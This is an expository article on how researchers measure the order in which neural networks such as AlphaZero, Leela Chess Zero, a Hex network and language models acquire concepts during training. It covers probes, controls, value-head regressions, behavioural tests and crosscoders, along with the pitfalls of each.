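# The order in which neural networks learn concepts during training

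## What it means for a network to learn one concept before another

A neural network acquires some abilities early in training and others late, and researchers can record the order. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) did this for DeepMind's chess program. As AlphaZero trained, material (the pieces each side has, weighted by their usual values) became a predictor of its evaluations of positions. King safety, threats and mobility became strong predictors only later.

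ChessBase, a publisher of chess software and news, called the sequence "surprisingly human-like", since beginners also start by counting pieces. AlphaZero was trained without human games, so it cannot have copied the sequence from them. The resemblance is weaker than it sounds, though, because the researchers looked only for concepts that people had already written down, and the comparison leaves out anything else the network learned.

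### Networks, training steps and checkpoints

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Its input is a list of numbers, which passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple nonlinear rule, such as setting negative results to zero. The results, called activations, are passed on to the next layer. For chess, the input is a stack of 8-by-8 grids, with one grid marking where a side's knights stand, another its pawns, and so on. The AlphaZero network that McGrath and colleagues studied has twenty layers in its main body, and each produces 16,384 activations for every chess position.

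Training starts from random weights and changes them. A program takes a batch of examples, compares the network's outputs with the desired ones, and expresses the discrepancy as a single number, the loss $L$. Calculus then gives, for every weight $w$, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. Gradient descent moves each weight a little in the opposite direction:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

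Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the update. A training step is one such update on one batch. The runs that McGrath and colleagues analysed lasted a million steps, with 4,096 positions in each batch. Nothing in the procedure refers to king safety or any other concept, so any concept the network learns is a by-product of lowering the loss.

A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved at a given training step. Researchers can run the same test on every checkpoint to see when the result changes. A concept's onset is the first checkpoint at which a chosen measure of the concept passes a stated threshold, and the emergence order ranks concepts by their onsets within one training run. Researchers choose both the measure and the threshold, and changing either can change the onset.

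### AlphaZero

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a program that starts with random weights and the rules of the game and learns by playing against itself. Its network has two outputs. The value head gives the expected result $v$ of the game, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, and the policy head gives a probability for each possible move. During play, Monte Carlo tree search looks ahead through possible continuations. It favours moves that the policy head rates as likely, moves that lead to positions with a high value, and moves it has rarely tried. After the game, gradient descent adjusts the network to bring the value head's output closer to the actual result and the policy head's output closer to the moves the search explored most. The updated network then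 plays the next games, so the training data change as the network improves. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading conventional engine, after about 300,000 training steps. McGrath and colleagues examined the network without the search.

### The chess concepts in one position

In this literature, a concept is a property of the input that people have defined and that a program can compute as a number or a yes/no label. Such programs already existed for chess. A conventional engine like Stockfish scored a position by computing dozens of handcrafted features, multiplying each by a weight and adding the results. McGrath and colleagues took many of their concepts from the evaluation code of Stockfish 8.

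In this made-up chess position, it is White's turn. (Letters name the columns from White's left, and numbers name the rows from White's side.) White has a king on g1 behind pawns on f2, g2 and h2, two more pawns side by side on d4 and e4, a rook on e1 and a bishop on d3. Black has a king on g8 with no pawns near it and a knight on f6. Black's other pieces are still on their starting squares: a rook on a8, a knight on b8 and pawns on a7, b7 and c7.

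Material is the total value of a side's pieces, with a pawn counted as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. White has 13 points and Black has 14, so Black is ahead by one point. Mobility is the number of useful moves a side's pieces have. Black's rook has none because its own pawn and knight block it, while White's rook can reach seven squares. King safety is how well a king is protected. White's king is behind three pawns, while Black's is in the open. Threats are current or imminent attacks on pieces. White can push the pawn from e4 to e5, where it attacks a knight worth three times as much. Space is the room a side has for its pieces. White's two central pawns guard c5, d5, e5 and f5, so a pawn could capture a black knight that landed on one of those squares.

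Material favours Black, and the other four concepts favour White. A network whose evaluation reflected only material would put Black slightly ahead, while one whose evaluation also reflected the other concepts might well put White ahead. Material is also by far the easiest of the five to compute, which matters for explanations based on simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to fit simpler functions first.

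The same concept name can have different definitions, both within and between studies. Stockfish 8 adjusts its piece values to the phase of the game, so McGrath and colleagues used two versions of material, the engine's and the plain 1-3-3-5-9 count. Stockfish's mobility depends on the squares that pieces attack, whereas *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) defines it by available moves or destinations. The definitions of space differ even more. Stockfish counts safe squares for knights and bishops on the four central columns, while the *Motifs* paper uses territorial control or an advanced front of pawns. Two studies could therefore correctly report different onsets for "space".

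Chess players also sort skills into tactical and positional. Tactical play uses short forcing sequences to win material or give checkmate, while positional play builds advantages that help many moves later. In the example, pushing the pawn at the knight is tactical, and keeping Black's rook shut in is positional. Some of the listed concepts involve both kinds of skill. An exposed king is a lasting weakness, but the attack that exploits it is usually tactical.

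### Three senses of "learned"

Saying that a chess network has "learned" king safety can mean that someone can read the concept off its activations, that the concept affects its output, or that the network acts on it. Studies of these networks have found cases where one of these is true and another is not.

To read a concept off the activations, researchers train a probe, a small and usually linear model that predicts the concept from the activations while the network itself stays fixed. The board position in the input already contains all the information about material or king safety, so a layer can only put that information into a form that a simple probe can use. McGrath and colleagues could read each side's piece count from the raw input and from every checkpoint, including the untrained one, so by this measure part of "material" was there before training began. The difference between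 the two sides' counts, which is what a player cares about, became readable only with training. A probe may also rely on something that merely accompanies the concept, and high accuracy on new positions does not rule that out.

A concept may be perfectly readable from a network's activations and still have no bearing on its evaluation. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), the journal version of the AlphaZero study, makes this point, then separately tests how well the concepts themselves predict the value head's output and how much weight each one gets. The finding at the head of this section, that AlphaZero's evaluations came to track material first, comes from that test. Because the test measures correlation, it does not show that an internal count of material caused the evaluations to do so. To establish a cause, researchers have to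 alter the activations that seem to carry the concept and watch whether the output changes. This method also has a weakness, since the altered activations may resemble nothing the network ever produces in normal use.

Acting on a concept is more demanding still, because the network has to choose the move the concept calls for. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) separated this from readability in Maia-2, a network that predicts the move a human player of a given rating would make. The researchers collected over a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at a low rating setting and the best move at a high one. Probes for 172 chess concepts were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy barely varied between the lowest and highest ratings. Yet in the lowest rating band, the network chose the best move only 14.4% of the time. When the researchers retrained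 only the final output layer, using a separate copy for each concept, that figure rose to 82.8%.

This is good evidence that the activations at low ratings held enough information for a strong move. It is weaker evidence about how the original network used them, because the new output layers had been trained on the correct answers. Jiao and colleagues also caution that their success does not show what mechanism causes the weak play. Still, a behavioural test (a set of inputs on which a network acts correctly only if it can use the concept) would have indicated that Maia-2 at its low setting lacked concepts that a probe easily finds.

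Information can influence a network's output without determining its answer. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines 8,648 chess puzzles that an intermediate layer of Leela Chess Zero, an open engine trained using AlphaZero's approach, solves but the final output gets wrong. In these puzzles the network computes a line of play rather than a concept in the strict sense, but the same reasoning applies. In one puzzle, the winning move had a final probability of 5.8%. Cutting a single internal connection that carries information about a later move in the winning line reduced this to 1.0%. The look-ahead was therefore already contributing to the output, even though the network ranked another move first. Adjusting the activations to put less emphasis on the opponent's threats produced the correct final answer in 71.7% of the puzzles, which suggests that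 a learned preference for safe play was outweighing the solution.

A probe might detect king safety in a chess network at one checkpoint, before the concept affects the network's evaluation and longer still before it guides moves. A ranking of concepts by when they emerge is meaningful if it applies the same measure to every concept. A study that used a probe for king safety but a behavioural test for material could find that king safety came first, even if material came first whenever both were judged by the same measure.

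### Training time and layer depth

Much recent work on chess networks identifies the layer at which each concept appears in a single trained network. This orders concepts by their depth in the network. Ordering them by when the network learned them requires comparing checkpoints from training, which may be hundreds of thousands of weight updates apart.

Some papers use words that suggest change during training, such as "learns" and "drift", to describe differences between the layers of a trained network. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (Du, Hong and colleagues, 2025) analysed a network trained on the board game Othello and found that early layers represent the edges of the board and deeper ones the tiles that change colour during play. Because it compares layers after training, it leaves open which of these features the network acquired first. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through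 the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) probed a trained chess network for concepts such as control of the centre. Accuracy reached about 85% in the early layers and fell to between 50% and 65% by the fifteenth of eighteen. This drift away from human concepts, as the paper describes it, occurs from layer to layer as the network processes a single position.

The depth of a network can impose an order on concepts that is unrelated to when the network learned them. In AlphaZero's network, each convolution combines information only from neighbouring squares, so a bishop's attack along a full diagonal takes several layers to compute. Short-range captures will therefore be readable at shallower layers than long-range ones, even in a fully trained network where both became readable at the same training step.

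To distinguish layer depth from training time, McGrath and colleagues trained a probe for every combination of layer and checkpoint and plotted each concept's results as a grid. In well-trained versions of AlphaZero, several concepts, including threats, are easier to read at an early layer than at later ones. The researchers attribute this to the network using these concepts as intermediate results, then discarding them or encoding them less directly. Researchers who probed only the last layer could miss such a concept at every checkpoint and conclude that the network never learned it.

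The order in which concepts appear across a network's layers does not show the order in which the network learned them, and the two are easiest to confuse when they look alike. In Leela Chess Zero, Sandmann and colleagues found that early and middle layers lean towards attack and late layers towards the safety of the player's own king. This resembles AlphaZero's training, in which king safety gained weight after material. But all of Leela's layers belong to one checkpoint, and their sequence would be the same if the network had learned king safety first.

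## How the order is measured

Researchers mainly use three methods to determine when a network learns a concept: probes fitted at every checkpoint, a regression that predicts the network's evaluations from concepts, and behavioural tests. These correspond roughly to the three senses of "learned". Each method scores the concept over the course of training, and the concept counts as learned when its score crosses a threshold.

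### Probes at every layer and checkpoint

McGrath and colleagues wrote each concept as a function $c(x)$ of the chess position $x$. The function for "has both bishops" returns 1 or 0, and the one for pawn lead returns 2 when the player is two pawns ahead. The king safety function returns Stockfish's continuous score for the player minus its score for the opponent. They took 93 functions from Stockfish 8 and wrote 116 more. They then drew positions from 100,000 human games, removed duplicates, ran the rest through AlphaZero's checkpoints and recorded the activations at every layer.

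Each of their linear probes multiplies the activations $z$ of one layer at one checkpoint by weights $w$ and adds a constant $b$. Apart from a small extra penalty on $b$, the fitting procedure minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(w \cdot z_n + b - c_n\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

over $N$ positions, about 100,000 for a continuous concept. The first term is the average squared error. The second, known as an L1 penalty, charges the probe for every unit of weight and drives most weights to exactly zero. With 16,384 activations available, an unpenalised probe could fit accidents of the sample. For a yes/no concept, the probe passes $w \cdot z + b$ through the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-x})$, which turns it into a probability.

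A continuous concept's score is the coefficient of determination, computed on 30,000 positions that played no part in the fitting:

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (c_m - g_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m - \bar{c})^2}$$

Here $g_m$ is the probe's prediction for position $m$ and $\bar{c}$ is the concept's average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. For yes/no concepts, the researchers balanced the data so that guessing is right half the time, then rescaled accuracy to $s = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$. Guessing scores 0, and a probe that is right 75% of the time scores 0.5.

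McGrath and colleagues plot each concept's scores on a grid of layers against training steps. They call this a what-when-where plot, and it shows what the network learned, when in training, and in which layers. To date when the network learned a concept, a researcher has to reduce the grid to a single curve, for example by taking the score of the best layer at each checkpoint.

McGrath and colleagues used the same positions and fitting procedure throughout, so they attribute any change in a score to the network. This reasoning is sound for following one concept over time, but an emergence order compares different concepts, and the network may not have learned two concepts equally well even if their scores are equal. They acknowledge that no particular score between 0 and 1 separates an absent concept from a present one, and they put more trust in sharp jumps in the score.

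The penalty itself is one reason for unequal scores. McGrath and colleagues imagine a network with 64 activations, one per square, each active when the opponent's queen can be captured on that square. These activations cover every case, but a penalised probe may put weight only on the squares where queens are most often captured, and so miss the other captures. They suspect that this lowers the scores for pawn concepts, which had many of the lowest scores, because there are so many pawns. The penalty also depends on the scale of the activations. If training doubles them, a probe needs only half the weight to make the same prediction, which halves the penalty, so its score can rise even though the network computes nothing new. Standardising the activations first would remove this effect.

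Using concepts defined by a chess engine also makes the scores harder to interpret. Stockfish's "threats" score combines which threats exist with how much each one is worth, so a network that detects every threat but values them differently will get a low score. McGrath and colleagues found such a disagreement when they examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total evaluation had its largest errors. In all 12 of these positions where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can leave out a capture in progress because the engine's search will play it out, while AlphaZero's network benefits more from accounting for it. An imperfect score here reflects a difference between the two programs, which more training would not necessarily remove.

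### Controls and selectivity

A high probe score may also come more from the probe than from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019) argued in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that the score depends on the probe's own ability to learn the task as well as on the network's representations. Most studies therefore use linear probes, which can do little computation of their own.

McGrath and colleagues used two controls. The first fits the same probe to the raw input, to see what the network adds. This baseline is not quite fair, because the input has 7,616 numbers and a layer has 16,384, and even random weights can expand the input into a form that suits a linear probe. The untrained checkpoint is the better comparison for dating when the network learns a concept. The second control replaces the concept with a random number for each position. This can expose overfitting, but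 it is a weak test of anything else, because no probe, however powerful, can predict random numbers for positions it was not fitted on.

The control tasks of Hewitt and Liang are harder to pass. In a part-of-speech task, for example, every distinct word receives a random tag and keeps it throughout. A powerful probe can memorise these tags and reuse them on new sentences, so its accuracy on them indicates how much it can do without help from grammar. Selectivity is the difference:

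$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, adapted the idea to Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling cells, each trying to connect two opposite edges of the board. They kept the labels but scrambled the boards, moving every cell to a new place according to one fixed rule. A scrambled board contains the same information, but its patterns have no meaning in Hex. They trained one probe to detect the concept from the network's activations on real boards and another to detect it from the activations on scrambled boards. The selectivity is the difference between the two probes' accuracy.

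This control works well for dating when a network learns a concept. A linear probe on the raw board does equally well on real and scrambled boards, since scrambling only relabels its inputs. The Hex network's first layer connects to every cell regardless of which cells are neighbours, so before training the network should treat the two kinds of board alike on average. Selectivity therefore starts near zero and grows only as the network becomes sensitive to real Hex patterns. The control would work less well on AlphaZero's chess network, whose convolutions combine neighbouring squares even before training.

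The control probe's accuracy limits how high selectivity can be. If the control probe is already 95% accurate, selectivity cannot exceed five points, however well the network represents the concept. Lovering and colleagues saw this with patterns called ladders, which had low selectivity because probes detected them easily. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, treats low selectivity as inconclusive because the probe may or may not have used irrelevant features. Using selectivity to date when a network learns a concept can therefore make an easy concept seem to be learned later than it was.

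Another objection is that the control assumes only the probe can learn random tags, when the network's own representations may carry the information needed for them. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) offered this explanation for its results with a method that prompts the language model itself instead of fitting a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on randomly assigned tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real parts of speech. That gap, called selectivity, was the smallest of any probe in the comparison, but the paper's other test ranked the method best.

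A control should also match the shortcut a probe is suspected of using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether transplanting an internal state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed. Early states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state came. One control therefore shuffled the success labels only among states from the same point in the reasoning. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases. The average gap in AUROC, a measure of how well a classifier ranks positives above negatives, was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. The chess controls described above include no equivalent, which would shuffle king-safety scores only among positions with the same number of pieces, since a probe could guess part of king safety from the phase of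 the game.

### Why probes cannot date material

Linear probes are particularly unhelpful for material, the first concept in AlphaZero's sequence. Each side's material is a weighted sum of the input grids, and a linear probe computes weighted sums, so it detects material even in an untrained network.

The difference between the two sides' material is also a weighted sum, yet it became readable only with training, which McGrath and colleagues attribute to the sparsity of their probes. A rough calculation, with made-up but plausible spreads and ordinary piece values, shows how the sparsity penalty could produce this result. To count one side's material exactly, a probe needs a weight of 1 on each of the 48 squares where a pawn can stand, 3 on each knight square and each bishop square, 5 on each rook square and 9 on each queen square, for a total of 1,328. Multiplying this total by $\lambda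 = 0.003$, the smallest value the researchers tried for continuous concepts, gives a penalty of about 4. One side's material varies widely over a game. If its standard deviation is 9 points, exact counting removes a squared error of 81, far more than the penalty it adds.

To predict the difference in material between the two sides, the probe has to count both, which doubles the penalty to about 8. But the two sides usually have similar material. If the standard deviation of the difference is 2 points, exact counting reduces the squared error by only 4, which is less than the penalty. Once a trained layer contains a single activation that tracks the difference, a probe can read it with one weight and almost no penalty.

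The probe's onset for material difference is therefore when the network begins to encode it in a few activations. A heavier penalty would tend to delay this onset, and with no penalty a probe could recover the difference from the raw board at step zero. Neither date shows when material began to affect AlphaZero's evaluations, so the claim that material came first has to rest on the regression.

### Predicting the value head from concepts

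The second instrument ignores the activations. Researchers compute the concepts directly from each position, record the value head's output $v$ for the same position, and look for the weighted combination of concepts that best reproduces it:

$$v \approx \tanh(w \cdot c + b)$$

The function tanh maps any number to the range between −1 and +1, and is also the last operation in AlphaZero's value head. McGrath and colleagues fitted a new set of weights at each checkpoint on 100,000 positions and tested them on 30,000 others. They minimised the absolute error because fitting with squared error gave piece values that were systematically too low.

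They ran the regression in two forms. One used only the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, so its weights amount to the network's piece values. The other used six Stockfish concepts: material, imbalance (a correction for particular combinations of pieces), king safety, mobility, space and threats. Stockfish's scores for these have different ranges, so the researchers divided each by its standard deviation. Each weight then gives the effect of a typical-sized advantage. If material has a weight of 0.4 and everything else is level, a material lead of one standard deviation gives an evaluation of tanh(0.4), about 0.38.

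This solves the problem with material. An untrained value head should not systematically favour the side with more pieces, even though the piece counts are in its input. Material should therefore start with a weight near zero and gain weight only when the evaluations begin to track it. In the AlphaZero run, this happened at about 16,000 steps, earlier than for the other concepts.

The weights are also an imperfect measure, because they grow when the value head becomes more confident. Suppose material has a weight of 0.4 and mobility 0.1 at one checkpoint, and these rise to 1.2 and 0.3 at a later one. The same lead in material now gives an evaluation of 0.83 instead of 0.38, but mobility still counts for a quarter as much as material. With an onset threshold of 0.2, mobility would be recorded as emerging between the two checkpoints and material as already present at the first, even though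 their relative importance did not change.

Such growth is likely in self-play. Early on, a player with an extra rook often fails to win, so the correct value of an extra rook is modest. As play improves, the same advantage decides more games. If all the weights grow in proportion, the concept with the largest final weight crosses any fixed threshold first, and the order of onsets is just the order of importance. Space had a low weight in AlphaZero and emerged late, which proportional growth explains as well as a real delay does. Dividing each weight by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights at that checkpoint would separate the two possibilities. In the example, this gives material an 80% share and mobility 20% at both checkpoints.

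Correlations between concepts can also distort the measured weights. A side with more pieces usually has more moves and more threats, so these scores tend to rise and fall together. Suppose that, before the tanh, a network's evaluation gives equal weights of 0.3 to material and mobility, and that the two have a correlation of 0.6. An ordinary least-squares regression that omits mobility gives material a weight of $0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.48$, because material's weight then includes part of mobility's effect. Including both concepts fixes this case, but no list of six covers everything a chess network might use, and any omitted concept that the network uses changes the weights of the listed concepts correlated with it. When two listed concepts are very closely correlated, many ways of dividing the weight between them fit almost equally well, so small changes in the sample can shift weight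 from one to the other.

The regression also adds up the concepts separately, so it cannot represent that an exposed king matters more when the opponent still has a queen, except where Stockfish's own formulas include this. A network could learn such an interaction early and still show only a small weight for king safety. A high error on the test positions gives some warning, because it shows that the regression fits poorly and that its weights therefore mean little.

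### Behavioural tests

Lovering and colleagues built their behavioural tests around known Hex patterns. The simplest is the bridge, where two pieces of the same colour have two empty cells between them and filling either cell would connect them. If the opponent fills one, the player can fill the other, so the connection is safe as long as the player knows to respond this way.

To test for the bridge, the researchers placed the pattern at a random spot on an empty board and connected it to the player's two edges. They gave the opponent a chain that would win if the player failed to respond, and added enough other pieces to make the position legal. They then played the opponent's move into the bridge and checked the network's reply. For cells that the network should leave empty because filling them cannot affect the result, they checked that it avoided them for the rest of the game. They generated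 100 boards for each concept.

The test boards need a threat of immediate loss. The Hex program, like AlphaZero, is trained to win but not to win quickly, so in a comfortable position it may postpone a winning connection for several moves. When Lovering and colleagues left out the opponent's winning chain, the pass rate fell, although the network might still have rated the right move as winning. A concept tested on such boards would seem to emerge late because the program harmlessly delays its wins.

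In each of these tests for a useful pattern, the opponent is about to complete a chain, so a network could pass by learning to block chains without learning anything specific to bridges. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge this but note that performance differed slightly between concepts. They regard passing as necessary but not sufficient for having the concept.

The result also depends on whether the policy head chooses the move alone or tree search looks ahead first. With search on, the whole program may pass a test of bridges well before the network could pass it unaided, so the test would give an earlier date. Pass-or-fail scoring is also coarse. In Hex, the correct move began to stand out from the alternatives before the program began to pass.

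Behavioural tests of language models usually consist of questions. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 91 simple tasks, such as putting a word into upper case or naming a country's capital, and counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the expected one. Several tasks have few questions, with 12 for each of three kinds of logic, ten for basic arithmetic and five for ignoring irrelevant text. On a ten-question test, a model whose true accuracy is 70% has a 38% chance of scoring at least 80%. Such luck can make the measured onset of a skill one or more checkpoints too early.

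### How the definition of onset can reverse the order

Liu and colleagues compare two ways of using a learning curve to decide when a model has learned a skill. An absolute threshold is the same for every skill, such as 80% accuracy. A relative threshold is a fraction of the best score the model reaches on that skill. The choice can reverse the order even when the measurements are perfect. Suppose accuracy ends at 0.95 on an invented skill A and at 0.55 on an invented skill B. With an absolute threshold of 0.50, the model learns A first, at 20,000 steps, and B at 50,000. With a relative threshold of 80% of the best score, it learns B first, reaching 0.44 at 30,000 steps, and A later, reaching 0.76 at 60,000.

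| Definition of onset | Skill A | Skill B | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of 0.50 | 20,000 steps | 50,000 steps | A |
| 80% of the skill's final accuracy | 60,000 steps (0.76) | 30,000 steps (0.44) | B |

Both rows are correct, but they measure different things. The absolute threshold shows when the network can perform a skill at a chosen standard, and the relative one shows when most of the learning is over. B comes first by the relative definition partly because there is so little of it left to learn. Liu and colleagues argue for absolute thresholds because a weak model can pass a relative threshold without being able to do the task. In their data, the order was much more consistent across models under absolute thresholds.

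An absolute threshold needs to be above the level of guessing, which varies by task. A threshold of 0.50 is hard to reach in translation, but guessing is enough to reach it on the true-or-false questions in the same set of tasks. If the threshold is high, some skills never reach it. In the example, B would have no onset with a threshold of 0.60. Liu and colleagues put such skills together at the end of the order, so if two models fail at the same tasks, their orders agree partly because of those shared failures.

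Lovering and colleagues used a third definition for Hex, the first checkpoint at which a score is 5% above its starting level. This low threshold detects the earliest signs of learning, long before a network is reliable, but noise can also trigger it. One of Liu and colleagues' alternative definitions guards against noise by requiring a score to stay above the threshold for three checkpoints in a row.

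Once each skill has a date, researchers often compare two runs with Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of skills and $d_i$ is the difference between skill $i$'s two ranks. Identical orders give 1, exactly reversed orders give −1, and unrelated ones average 0. If two runs learn four skills in the same order except that the first two change places, $\rho$ is 0.8. The measure takes no account of how far apart the onsets were, so exchanging two skills learned almost together costs as much as exchanging neighbours separated by half the training run.

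When checkpoints are far apart, concepts often seem to emerge at almost the same time. AlphaZero was saved every 1,000 training steps, but McGrath and colleagues made some of their comparisons using only the checkpoints at 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 steps. A skill that is missing at 32,000 steps and present at 64,000 could have appeared anywhere in between. Lovering and colleagues had about 20 checkpoints for the whole Hex run, so concepts that seem to develop together may have developed one after another between checkpoints. Liu and colleagues also used about 20 checkpoints per language model, over as much as a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. They describe the spacing as roughly 20 billion tokens, though 20 evenly spaced checkpoints over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart.

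### Following features without choosing the concepts first

Each method so far starts from a list of human concepts and can only date the concepts on that list. The alternative is to let an algorithm find recurring patterns in the activations, called features, and interpret them afterwards. McGrath and colleagues tried a version of this on the fully trained AlphaZero, breaking each layer's activations into 36 components. Some corresponded to possible moves or to the number of opposing pieces that could reach a square, but most of those in later layers remained unexplained. The method also had no way to match components across checkpoints, which is necessary to date when a feature was learned.

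A crosscoder deals with the matching by analysing several checkpoints together. In the usual design, the same input $x$ goes through each checkpoint $t$, giving activations $a_t(x)$. An encoder combines them into one list of features $f(x)$, and a separate decoder for each checkpoint tries to rebuild that checkpoint's activations from the shared list:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_t E_t\, a_t(x) + b\Big), \qquad \hat{a}_t(x) = D_t\, f(x) + d_t$$

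ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training adjusts the encoder matrices $E_t$, the decoder matrices $D_t$ and the constants $b$ and $d_t$ so that the rebuilt activations are accurate, with a penalty that keeps most features at zero for any one input. Each feature has its own column in every $D_t$. If its column is close to zero for an early checkpoint and large for a later one, the feature arose between them. If both columns are large, both checkpoints have the feature.

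*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applied crosscoders to pairs and triplets of language-model checkpoints, including some from Pythia, a family of open models, after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training. It sorted features into shared and checkpoint-specific ones. It also estimated each feature's indirect effect, meaning how much the model's performance on a task depends on that feature, which a probe cannot measure. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-training* (2025), by Ge, Shu and colleagues, also tracks features across pre-training.

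To check that little was lost, *Crosscoding Through Time* replaced the models' activations with the rebuilt ones and measured how much the next-token prediction loss rose. The rise was mostly below 0.2, but it reached about 0.35 for checkpoints much further apart in training, and more features never became active. The method therefore works least well over the long spans in which a model changes most.

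Crosscoders also require some human judgement. Someone has to name each feature, typically by reading the passages that activate it most, and can misread them. A concept that broadens during training is also hard to represent, because a feature has only one activation for a given input, shared by all the checkpoints. If a model first detects a single noun and later a whole class of nouns, the crosscoder may record two features, one that fades and one that appears. The researcher then has to decide whether the concept began with the first feature or the second.

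## The sequence in AlphaZero's chess training

In their 2021 preprint, McGrath and colleagues reported that material began to matter in AlphaZero's evaluations at about 16,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed at about 32,000, and space came late. The journal version, published in November 2022, keeps the broad order but changes some of the timings and moves space from the end of the sequence to the beginning.

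In both versions, the researchers tested checkpoints from million-step training runs on positions from human games. The choice of positions matters most for the early checkpoints. At 2,000 steps, AlphaZero was probably still learning from games close to random play, in which players leave their kings exposed and give pieces away. A network could learn to punish an exposed king in such games and show no sign of it on positions from competent human play. The sequence is therefore the order in which concepts came to matter in positions typical of human games.

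### When each concept began to count

The researchers dated each concept using the regression that predicts the value head's output from six Stockfish concepts. For the journal version, they ran it on three training runs that started from different random weights, and looked for the checkpoint at which each concept's average weight differed from zero with 95% confidence. None did at the start of training. The weights for material and space did at 2,000 steps. Those for king safety, threats and mobility did only after 8,000 steps, and they stayed small until about 32,000 steps, when they began to rise substantially. Imbalance gained a tiny weight at 32,000 steps, which soon fell back to about zero.

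For material, the dates of 2,000 and 16,000 steps are compatible because they mark different stages of learning. The earlier date comes from a significance test, which detects the first trace of a concept and would detect it sooner with more training runs. The later date is closer to when the weight became large enough to matter. The journal version describes material as largely learned between 10,000 and 30,000 steps and refined afterwards, while ChessBase puts the rapid jump in its importance at around 32,000. A single curve that rises above zero early, climbs steeply from 10,000 steps and then levels off would fit most of these descriptions.

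Space is harder to place in the order, and neither version of the paper settles its position. It can be both early and late only if its weight was detectable but very small for much of training. This could happen because Stockfish's space score also rises with the number of pieces a side has. Early in training, a network may favor having more pieces before it has learned what each kind is worth. Stockfish's material score would capture only part of that preference, and the regression could assign some of the rest to space. Chance is another possible explanation, since six independent tests at the 95% level have about a one-in-four chance of producing at least one false positive.

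The learning of material and mobility also overlapped. According to the journal version, AlphaZero's value head gradually incorporated mobility between steps 10,000 and 30,000, the same period in which it learned most of material. The researchers write that it seems reasonable for a basic understanding of material to come before a rudimentary understanding of mobility. The measured evidence for this order is that material's weight became detectable earlier than mobility's and did most of its growing earlier.

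| Training steps | What changed | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Material and space first had detectable weights | Regression on the value head |
| After 8,000 | King safety, threats and mobility had detectable weights | Regression on the value head |
| 10,000–30,000 | AlphaZero learned most of material's importance and began to take in mobility | Regression on the value head |
| 25,000–60,000 | AlphaZero adopted standard openings | Policy head's move probabilities |
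| From about 32,000 | The weights of king safety, threats and mobility rose substantially | Regression on the value head |
| From about 32,000 | Many concepts became much easier to read from the activations | Probes |
| After about 100,000 | Stockfish's material score became harder to read from later layers | Probes |
| After 128,000 | Piece values came close to the conventional ones | Regression on piece counts |

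Most of the dates from the regressions are doublings of one another, which suggests that the researchers examined checkpoints at doubling intervals and that the concepts could have emerged considerably earlier. The table also covers only about the first eighth of the run, and AlphaZero trained for more than 800,000 steps after its piece values had settled.

### Material started first but was not finished first

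McGrath and colleagues ran the regression on piece counts using only positions where the two sides' pieces differed in number. They divided each piece's weight by the pawn's, so a rook with a value of 5 is worth five pawns. These values approached the conventional ones only after 128,000 steps, long after the weights of king safety, threats and mobility had started to rise.

AlphaZero therefore used material before it valued the pieces accurately. A network that rates a position higher for having more pieces already gives material a positive weight, even if it rates a knight as highly as a rook. Part of the delay may also arise because every piece's value is a ratio to the pawn's weight, so all the other values change when that weight does. An extra pawn often decides a game only if it reaches the far end of the board and becomes a queen. Weak players seldom manage this, so the pawn's weight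 may be slow to settle in self-play.

*How AlphaZero Learns Chess*, Doggers's article for Chess.com, describes the weight of material as rising early in training, reaching a plateau, and then declining as mobility and king safety became more important. Growing confidence in the value head cannot make material's weight fall while king safety's rises, so the relative weights of the concepts in AlphaZero's evaluations must have changed, as well as the strength of those evaluations. Growing confidence may still explain the period before the decline, when the weights were rising together.

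In a similar reversal, probes became better at predicting Stockfish's material score from AlphaZero's activations during early training, but after about 100,000 steps they became worse at predicting it from the later layers. Doggers connects this with *Game Changer*, in which the chess players Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan observed from AlphaZero's games that it evaluated material imbalances differently from Stockfish. The decline is compatible with AlphaZero having conventional piece values on average. A regression estimates a rook's average value over many positions, and a network can match that average while valuing the rook very differently in a particular position, such as when it is shut in behind its own pawns.

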